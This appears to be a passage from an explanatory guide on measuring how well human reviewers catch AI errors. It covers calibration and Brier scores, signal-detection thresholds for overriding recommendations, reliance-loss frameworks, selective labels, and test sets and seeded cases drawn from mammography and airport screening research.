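Reviewers also have reasons to sound surer than they are, especially if a manager reads the answers. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving participants a financial incentive to answer honestly. Participants reported probabilities on a slider with no starting position, so no default could influence their answers. The researchers then picked one round at random, and the participant's chance of a $5 bonus depended on how close the stated probability was to the truth. They gave few details of the payment rule, but told participants that honest answers gave the best chance of winning.

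### Calibration tables and the Brier score

Suppose a reviewer has stated a confidence for each of 200 decisions, and the organisation has reference answers for all of them. A calibration table groups the decisions by stated confidence and compares it with the share that were right:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
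| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 99% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

This reviewer's confidence is accurate in the doubtful cases but too high in the rest. A calibration curve plots the same table, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct decisions on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and this reviewer's curve falls below it. The last row of the table is weak evidence because it covers only 20 decisions, so one more mistake would have lowered the share correct by five percentage points.

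The simplest summary is the difference between average confidence (79.7 percent here) and overall accuracy (71.5 percent). It can miss miscalibration, because a reviewer who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones can have a difference of zero.

The Brier score avoids this by scoring each decision separately. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then over $N$ decisions

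$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In the third row of the table, the reviewer says 90 percent and is right 75 percent of the time, which gives

$$0.75 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.25 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.0075 + 0.2025 = 0.21$$

Saying 75 percent would have given 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. No other answer does better on those cases, so a reviewer who wants a good Brier score should report what they believe. This holds because the score squares the distance between $q$ and $o$. If it used the plain distance, the reviewer's best answer would be 100 percent, with an average distance of 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the honest answer of 75 percent.

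The score for the whole table is 0.207, which by itself is hard to interpret. It has three components:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{reliability}}_{0.010} - \underbrace{\text{resolution}}_{0.007} + \underbrace{\text{uncertainty}}_{0.204}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of decisions that were right, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much that share varies between the rows. If it were the same in every row, resolution would be zero, and the reviewer's confidence wouldn't help identify which decisions were wrong. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong (0.715 × 0.285), so it depends only on how often the reviewer is right.

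Uncertainty usually makes up most of the total, so Brier scores are comparable only between reviewers who have judged the same cases. Even then, the less accurate reviewer can get the better score. Of the two loan officers compared earlier, A (92 of 100 decisions right, always 60 percent confident) scores 0.176, and B (80 right, always 80 percent confident) scores 0.16. B's score is lower, and therefore better, even though B accepted all of the AI's errors. It seems safer to report accuracy, reliability and resolution separately.

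### Knowing which decisions are wrong

B has perfect reliability and zero resolution. Suppose another officer also gets 80 of 100 decisions right, but reports 90 percent confidence on 50 of them (45 right) and 70 percent on the other 50 (35 right). This officer is also perfectly calibrated, and their confidence helps distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. If the lender sends the 50 less confident decisions for a second opinion, it will recheck 15 of the 20 mistakes. With B, it would have to pick 50 decisions at random and would recheck about 10 mistakes.

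Psychologists call this second ability metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it is meta-d′, a relative of d′ calculated from confidence ratings. A meta-d′ of zero means that people's confidence is unrelated to whether their answers are right. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reported a meta-d′ of only 0.13 for people with AI guidance and 0.09 for people with human guidance. A system that used those participants' confidence to choose which decisions needed a second opinion would have done little better than choosing at random.

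*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment showing that calibration can improve while this ability stays much the same. The 300 novice participants judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally worked alone. The AI was 94 percent accurate for everyone, but the groups saw different versions of its output. One group saw its original probabilities, which were rather cautious. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were therefore mostly close to 0 or 100 percent. A third saw only its verdicts.

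Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its reliability fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. When these participants said 90 percent, they were looking at a blast about 68 percent of the time at the start and about 77 percent by the end, according to the averages of the researchers' fitted curves. But accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, between 2.6 and 3.8 percentage points, and the cautious group's resolution didn't improve measurably more than the others'. Its members seem mainly to have learned to sound less certain. A hospital that tracked only calibration would have recorded a large improvement, even though these participants were no better than the other groups at recognising blasts.

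### Do better-calibrated people gain more from AI?

Calibration still matters for its own sake, because someone who knows how often they are wrong should know when to take advice. Caplin and colleagues tested this with 732 Americans recruited online, who looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. The researchers left out anyone close to 21, so half of the people were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26.

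They randomly assigned 493 participants to get help from an AI in four of the eight blocks of 20 photographs, while the other 239 got no AI help. The first group knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. From the blocks without AI, the researchers measured each person's ability (the share of faces correctly judged as over or under 21) and calibration (how close average confidence was to that share). They looked at how much the AI helped in the remaining blocks.

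The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average effect. People of low ability gained more than people of high ability. The estimated gain was largest, at nearly 10 points, for people with low ability and good calibration, compared with less than 3 points for people with high ability and poor calibration.

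Most participants were overconfident, by 10.6 points on average. The more confident ones did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests that they ignored good advice, while the less confident ones did relatively badly where the AI was wrong. Of the participants who had AI help, 68 percent would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how AI and calibration affect inequality between participants. Without AI, the gap in predicted accuracy between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.84 points. With AI, it was 3.86 points, or 34 percent smaller. They estimate that with AI and perfect calibration it would have been 2.30 points, 61 percent smaller than the original 5.84, because the least able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. Without AI, perfect calibration would have barely changed the gap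 (5.80 points).

That last estimate is the least reliable, because the researchers randomised who got the AI but not who was well calibrated. Well-calibrated people may be more careful, and careful people may be better at using advice. Scores on a test of general reasoning didn't explain the difference, but that test doesn't measure carefulness. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version published in the journal *Management Science* in 2026, draws the same conclusions.

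The link is weaker among professionals. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), a co-author of the original paper, applied nearly the same measures to 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. The reference answer was the average opinion of five experts. The AI raised accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, one standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52.

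However, calibration alone had no relationship with the gain; the link appears only after adjusting for accuracy. The link also loses statistical significance in several of Martin's own checks. These include giving each radiologist equal weight, where it only just misses significance, and measuring calibration row by row, as in a calibration table, instead of comparing two averages. Martin didn't register the analysis in advance. The result is consistent with the first experiment, but I wouldn't expect a hospital to benefit much from choosing reviewers by calibration alone.

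A stronger test is to change people's confidence and measure the effect. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) estimated from experiments with 121 people that moving self-confidence to a chosen level could improve joint performance by nearly 50 percent. That figure is an upper bound, and the experiment by Ma and colleagues is a reason for caution because better calibration in that study left people just as likely to follow bad advice.

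### How much evidence an override should require

A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and still override too readily or too seldom, because calibration doesn't settle what to do with a probability. If a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a recommendation is wrong, whether to override depends on the consequences. Call accepting a wrong recommendation a miss. Overriding is the better choice when

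$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \times \text{cost of a miss} > \Pr(\text{right}) \times \text{cost of a false override}$$

If missing an error and overriding a correct recommendation are equally harmful, the reviewer should override when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false override, the threshold falls to a 1/11 chance of error, or about 9 percent. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold is about 1 percent.

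Signal detection theory turns this into a value for the criterion, the amount of evidence of error a reviewer needs before overriding. Peh and colleagues give the formula for people checking AI work. The reviewer should override when the case looks at least β times as typical of a wrong recommendation as of a right one, where

$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false override}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

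Each cost here is the whole difference between handling that kind of case badly and handling it well. As Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain, the best criterion is then

$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

and the rates that follow from it are

$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad \text{false override rate} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

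where Φ turns standard deviations back into a proportion.

If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false override, then β is (0.95/0.05) × (1/10) = 1.9. Its logarithm is 0.642, so c is 0.43. The catch rate is Φ(0.32), or 63 percent, and the false override rate is Φ(−1.18), or 12 percent. The table adds two other harm ratios for the same reviewer and AI.

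| Cost of a miss, relative to a false override | Best criterion | Catch rate | False override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 11% | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 12% | 87% |
| 100 | −1.11 | 97% | 64% | 39% |

When a miss is a hundred times as costly, the best this reviewer can do is to override nearly two thirds of the correct recommendations and be right 39 percent of the time. Judged by accuracy, that looks disastrous. But in 1,000 cases the mistakes would cost the equivalent of about 770 false overrides, against 5,000 for accepting everything. If the same reviewer kept to the threshold that suits a ratio of ten, the cost would be about 1,980. (At such rates, a sensible organisation would probably have the reviewer send cases for a closer look instead of reversing them outright, which would make a false alarm cheaper.)

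The right behaviour therefore depends on how bad a miss is, and an organisation can't say whether a catch rate of 63 percent is good until it has decided that. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a miss would have to be for a reviewer's criterion to be ideal. Reviewers A and D, from the earlier comparison of override rates, had the same d′ of 2.36 and faced an AI that was wrong 10 percent of the time. A's criterion of 0.65 would be ideal if a miss were about twice as bad as a false override, and D's criterion of 0 would be ideal if it were nine times as bad. D was less accurate than the AI alone, but is the better of the two reviewers where a miss really is nine times as bad. Asking a manager whether "nine times" sounds right is probably more useful than asking what the criterion should be.

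The best threshold also changes when the AI improves. If errors fall from 5 percent of cases to 1 percent, with a cost ratio of ten, the same reviewer should catch only 22 percent of them, because a larger share of the suspicious-looking cases are now correct. An organisation that tracks catch rates from year to year could mistake the drop for complacency. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a similar conclusion with a model that counts only accuracy, in which taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. A weaker reviewer should also override less often. With a d′ of 0.5, 5 percent errors and a cost ratio of ten, the best catch rate is 15 percent.

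People tend not to find these thresholds on their own. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for recognising the high one. The best criterion was about −0.4. Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, a third of the way from neutral to the best criterion, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05. People commonly shift their criteria too little in such tasks. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a theory that people misplace their criteria because they misjudge how often the target occurs, what the outcomes are worth, or how alike targets and non-targets look. Reviewers could misjudge all three. If they behave like these participants, they will override too much when misses do little harm and too little when misses do great harm,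 but loan officers may not respond to losses as volunteers respond to small rewards.

### When a calibration score misleads

Which calibration errors matter also depends on how harmful misses are relative to false overrides. Suppose again that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false override, so a reviewer should override when the chance of error is above 9 percent. One reviewer puts that chance at 60 percent for a group of recommendations of which 90 percent are wrong. Another puts it at 5 percent for a group of which 15 percent are wrong. The first reviewer's gap adds 0.09 to the Brier score for that group, and the second's adds only 0.01. But the first reviewer still makes the right decision, which is to override, while the second accepts. In every 100 such cases, the second reviewer lets through 15 errors, which do as much harm as 150 false overrides. Overriding all 100 would have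 produced only 85 false overrides.

An organisation where errors have serious consequences should look most closely at the part of the calibration table near its own threshold, because reviewers can score well overall and still be poorly calibrated there. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* makes a related point by deriving separate rules for how best to report confidence when the goal is accuracy, reward or calibration.

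When wrongly accepting a recommendation does much more harm than wrongly overriding one, a reviewer may override because the recommendation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The reviewer is then only 10 percent confident that the override is correct, and may reasonably hesitate to write that down. It is better to ask, "How likely is it that the AI's recommendation is wrong?" That question makes sense at any threshold, and the organisation can then apply the threshold itself.

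### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The criterion and d′ don't measure how much a reviewer loses through a badly placed threshold and how much through failing to spot errors. Guo and colleagues provide a way to do this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. It requires the reviewer's own first decision, and it compares the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the reviewer's first decision and the AI's recommendation, and who knows how likely each is to be right. The framework uses five quantities:

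- the baseline, which is the score from always following whichever of the two, reviewer or AI, is better overall;
- the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between them case by case;
- the reliance level, which is how often someone follows the AI when the two disagree;
- the constrained benchmark (Guo and colleagues call it "mis-reliant"), which is the best score possible at the reviewer's actual reliance level;
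- the reviewer's actual score.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that combining the reviewer and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{\text{benchmark} - \text{constrained benchmark}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{\text{constrained benchmark} - \text{actual score}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

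The first is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

In the earlier table of 400 cases, the reviewer and the AI were both right 270 times and disagreed 100 times. Of those 100 disagreements, the AI was right in 80, and the reviewer followed it in 72 and ended up right in 68. Now suppose the file shows which disagreements involve out-of-date records. The AI is right in 76 of the 80 disagreements with current records, and the reviewer is right in 16 of the 20 with old records.

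| | How the 100 disagreements go | Right decisions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AI every time | 350 |
| Benchmark | AI for current records, reviewer for old ones | 362 |
| Constrained benchmark | AI in 72 cases with current records, reviewer in the rest | 354.8 |
| Actual reviewer | AI in 72 cases, less well chosen | 338 |

The ideal reliance level is 80 percent and the reviewer's is 72 percent, so by this definition the reviewer relies on the AI slightly too little. The reliance loss is 7.2/12 = 0.6 and the discrimination loss is 16.8/12 = 1.4. Persuading the reviewer to trust the AI more would recover at most 7 of the 24 decisions lost. Teaching the reviewer to check the date of the records could recover most of the rest.

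Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, and with various kinds of explanation or none. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. Yet this lowered their performance very little, since the constrained benchmark was almost as high as the benchmark itself. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying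 to adjust people's general trust in it.

The benchmark is hard to estimate, so the size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. When every case is a different piece of text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew how each case in the data turned out. This overstates what any person could achieve and so inflates the estimated loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions held.

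The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a reviewer who can set a loan at any amount. A discrimination loss can arise because the reviewer misjudges the AI or their own first answers. A calibration table for those first answers would help to tell which.

Unlike the Brier score, the framework can weigh errors by their consequences, because its score can measure money or harm as easily as the number of right answers. In the example, suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation does 100 times as much harm as overriding a right one. Even when the records are current, following the AI then has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per disagreement, compared with 0.95 for overriding it. The ideal reliance level falls from 80 percent to zero, and the reviewer who followed the AI in 72 percent of disagreements would be relying on it far too much.

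## Getting cases whose right answer is known

Apart from the figures in a review log, every score so far depends on somebody knowing which of the AI's recommendations were wrong. An organisation can find this out in five ways. It can wait to see how cases turn out, ask a panel to judge them again, or look for disagreements between the AI and decisions that reviewers recorded before seeing its recommendation. It can also test reviewers on a prepared set of cases, or plant cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among their ordinary work. Which of these is practical depends mostly on the kind of decision:

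| Source of reference answers | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Decisions whose result appears soon, whatever the reviewer chose, such as demand forecasts | Refused loans, bail, slow-growing diseases |
| Blind re-review by a panel | Decisions that experts can judge from the file, such as scans or expense claims | Decisions that depend on an interview or on future events |
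| Judgment-first records | Quick decisions that reviewers can make unaided | Long reviews, which reviewers would have to do twice |
| Offline test sets | Rare but serious errors, and comparisons between people who do the same job | Finding out how careful reviewers are on an ordinary day |
| Seeded cases | High-volume work based on a file or an image | Reviews that take hours or involve meeting the person concerned |

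### Later outcomes

Outcomes are cheap, since a lender records repayments anyway. But the lender sees an outcome only if somebody approved the loan. Suppose an AI recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. Officers override 200 of these refusals, and 120 of the 200 borrowers repay. The lender then knows that 60 percent of the overrides were right. It still doesn't know the catch rate, because that depends on how many of the other 800 applicants would have repaid:

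| Would have repaid, out of the 800 refused | Wrong refusals in total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100% |
| 80 | 200 | 60% |
| 400 | 520 | 23% |
| 800 | 920 | 13% |

The false override rate is just as uncertain and could be anywhere from 9 to 100 percent. When the AI recommends approval, the missing outcomes are instead those of the overrides. The lender sees the bad loans that officers accepted, but never learns whether the applicants they turned down would have defaulted.

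Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice among the other fields that have it. For example, a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge released them.

Refused applicants would not necessarily have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a further complication, that the human may have acted on information the algorithm never had. For example, a loan officer might refuse someone because of an evasive answer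 in the meeting. The data may then support only a range of values, like the one in the table.

A lender can narrow the range by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, though this leads to some extra defaults. A court would struggle to justify releasing defendants at random for the same purpose.

Outcomes can also take years to appear. For the experiment described below, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe accepted a mammogram as normal only if it was followed by at least two years without any sign of cancer. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a handful of them are weak evidence about any one officer.

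### Blind re-review by a panel

A panel of experts can supply answers that outcomes can't, such as whether a refused applicant met the lender's own criteria. The panel should see neither the AI's recommendation nor the reviewer's decision, since either could sway its members. It also needs a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted. If it looks only at overrides, it can find how many were right but will miss every error that a reviewer let through. Including accepted recommendations makes panels expensive, because if the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, experts have to judge about 20 cases for every error they find.

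Knowing what happened later helps a panel establish whether a recommendation was wrong, but it also makes the error look more obvious than it was. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, note that estimates of the share of cancers missed on earlier mammograms range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the person looking back knows about the later diagnosis. A panel judging whether a competent reviewer should have spotted the error therefore shouldn't know the outcome.

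Panels can also be wrong together. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and other cells. When only 10 percent of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51 percent of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. This follows from arithmetic. If each member of a panel has a 40 percent chance of spotting a certain kind of error, and they judge independently, a majority of three will spot it with probability

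$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.35$$

Enlarging the panel makes the problem worse, but it helps to give the members something the reviewers lacked, such as more time, extra documents or a biopsy result.

### Judgment-first records

In judgment-first review, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's. This produces a list of cases where the two disagree. Someone still has to establish who was right in each, but checking only these cases takes much less work than checking all of them.

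Checking only the disagreements saves work but can overstate the catch rate. In the earlier table of 400 cases, the reviewer's first decision shared 30 of the AI's 50 errors. An organisation that checked only the disagreements would miss those 30 and calculate a catch rate of 40 percent instead of 16. Adding a random sample of the agreements to the check would correct this.

### Offline test sets and PERFORMS

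A test set is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers. Reviewers work through it knowing that it is a test. Their scores are comparable because everyone sees the same cases. The organisers can also include many more errors than a reviewer would see in a normal month.

Everyone who reads images for UK breast screening must take part in PERFORMS, a well-established scheme of this kind. Screening centres send it difficult, anonymised cases, and expert radiologists judge how hard and how suitable they are. Participants report on each case as they would at work and immediately see how their decisions compare with the expert panel's. Each set has 60 cases, including a high proportion of challenging cancers, and new sets appear twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). In October 2021, PERFORMS added an optional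 set about features that don't require recalling the woman for more tests, because unnecessary recalls were increasing. An organisation testing reviewers of AI would likewise need plenty of correct recommendations that look suspicious.

PERFORMS scores reflect real screening performance to some extent. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen and James, 2020) found that readers with outlying scores on the test detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for other readers. An earlier paper, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019), compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their real results. Readers who found many cancers in practice had better scores than readers who both found few cancers and recalled many women unnecessarily.

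A difference of seven cancers per 10,000 women matters a great deal to those seven women, but it is a rather small basis for judging one reader. It is a difference between group averages, and some readers with poor test scores will be good at their jobs. A low score seems to justify checking a reader's real results before doing anything drastic.

### The prevalence effect

Another drawback of test sets is that errors are far more common in them than in ordinary work. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

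Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a three-hour session.

| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
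| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows apply the formulas given earlier to the published rates. In the test, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. They were more willing to flag a case in the test, and perhaps also better at telling cancers from normal tissue, although the difference in false alarms could be chance. The test also differed from ordinary work in that the radiologists knew no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but the opposite happened.

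Other research suggests that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals were no less prone to this than novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller.

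Some of this shift is sensible. In the previous section, the best criterion gave a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 a catch rate of 63 percent when 5 percent of recommendations were wrong and a miss did ten times as much harm as a false override. In a test where half are wrong, the best criterion for the same reviewer falls to −1.54, and the catch rate rises to 99 percent. Real reviewers adjust less, but a catch rate from a test set is still a poor estimate of the catch rate on an ordinary day. Sensitivity should carry over better if the errors in the test are about as hard to spot as real ones.

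### Threat image projection at airports

The best-documented way to plant test cases in ordinary work is threat image projection, which many airports use to test the security officers (screeners) who check X-rays of passengers' bags. In between 1 and 4 percent of bags, the machine adds a stored image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the X-ray. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, somebody inspects the bag further. A screener who misses a projection also gets a message saying so, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

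A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they detect, equivalent to a catch rate. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they can resume screening, so it matters whether the scores measure anything real.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first examined reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's projections into two random halves and checked how well the hit rates in the two halves agreed. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below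 0.9. That is adequate for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took 214 projections on average. (The next section deals with how many cases an organisation needs.)

Reliability got worse over the four years. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 projections in the first six months and 189 in the last six. The average hit rate had risen, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become better at their job, or they may have recognised the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year, while the average screener saw 345 projections every six months.

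Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of about 1,190 tests, which covered some 470 screeners (the paper's totals vary slightly). Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item (the paper gives the odds ratio as both 1.46 and 1.48). If an average screener finds 79 percent of real items, one who scores a standard deviation above average would find roughly 85 percent, and one who scores a standard deviation below would find roughly 72 percent.

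This is useful evidence that performance on planted cases is related to performance on real ones, but it has limits. The scores were based on an average of 1,072 projections per screener, and a score based on 100 would predict less well. Some of the projections came after the covert test, so the scores were not strictly predictions of its results. Hit rates were also higher for projections than for real items, so a screener who catches 90 percent of projections probably catches fewer than 90 percent of weapons.

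Both measures also leave out false alarms. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that hit rates depend on how readily screeners raise an alarm as well as on their ability to detect threats, so the link between projections and covert tests could partly reflect readiness to stop a bag. The airport's system counted rejected bags, but many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers hadn't taken out, so Buser and colleagues couldn't treat rejections as false alarms.

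Realism is the other weak point. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections from their own airport and judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, some items appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay in full view on top of a small purse. The figure was 8 percent for items projected onto bags and 65 percent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray. These screeners had just had an hour's introduction to such flaws. When the question was only whether an image looked artificial, the figure was 14 percent, which may be closer to what people notice at work.

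Screeners also search each bag from scratch, while a reviewer of AI starts from a recommendation. The airport research is therefore good evidence that planting cases can work, but it doesn't show how often people catch an AI's mistakes.

### How seeding changes what it measures

Seeded cases avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they increase the number of errors reviewers encounter. This can weaken the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Airports regard this as a benefit, since more frequent threats should keep screeners alert. But an organisation that wants to know how its reviewers would do without seeds may overestimate the share of errors they would catch.

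Seeds raise the overall share of errors proportionally more when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose seeds make up 2 percent of the work and half of them are wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of ordinary cases, the overall share of errors rises to 5.9 percent. If it is wrong in 0.5 percent, the share triples to about 1.5 percent. Evans and colleagues caused a similar increase, from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and thought it too small to matter. An organisation can avoid any change by making seeds wrong as often as ordinary recommendations, but at a 5 percent error rate it would need 1,000 seeds to get 50 wrong ones.

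Feedback on seeded cases can affect reviewers more than the seeds themselves. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback and points only on those. The share of the other images that showed blast cells stayed at 20 percent throughout. When blasts also made up 20 percent of the images with feedback, users missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the blasts in the images without feedback. When blasts made up half of the images with feedback, users missed fewer of them in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. Users seem to have judged how common blasts were from the cases on which they got feedback.

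Reviewers of AI could easily do the same. If they get instant feedback on seeds, and half the seeds are wrong, they may start overriding more of the ordinary recommendations too. That could be desirable where misses do great harm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested several ways to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. An organisation that only wants a measurement should hold back the results and report them every few months.

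### A procedure for seeding AI recommendations

The safest cases to seed are old ones in which the AI made a mistake. Changing the recommendation on a live case could put a real applicant or patient at risk. An organisation can collect old mistakes from panel re-reviews, complaints, appeals and overrides that proved right. It shouldn't rely on overrides alone, because they include only errors that somebody caught, and the errors nobody caught are probably harder to spot. Evans and colleagues included some mammograms that the original reader had passed as normal and in which a radiologist could see the cancer only in hindsight.

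Invented errors tend to be too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that 100 errors planted in psychology papers to test AI reviewers were so basic that the models caught them easily. Making them harder involved deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The equivalent in lending would be a recommendation that looks sound until the officer notices that last year's accounts are missing. If reviewers catch nearly every planted error, their scores can't distinguish good reviewers from very good ones, so Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

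The seeds must include correct recommendations, checked as carefully as the wrong ones. Otherwise the organisation will reward reviewers for suspicion, as the airports did. Unchecked ordinary cases can't serve as the correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrides one may well be right.

Seeds should also look exactly like live cases, including the label that says the recommendation comes from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed why in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's answers, a list of which ones were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for half the teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 for the rest, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposal to either "a colleague" or an automatic grading system. They had checked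 that ChatGPT makes similar grading mistakes.

Teachers who saw a harsh mark from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. When the harsh mark was labelled as an AI's instead, the gap was 22 percent larger after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, and 14 percent larger without the adjustment. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. A lender that presented its seeds as a colleague's proposals could therefore get the wrong catch rate. It should also include both wrong refusals and wrong approvals among its seeds, since reviewers may treat the two differently. The experiment was a short online survey in which the teachers' marks affected nobody, so the size of the effect at work could be quite different.

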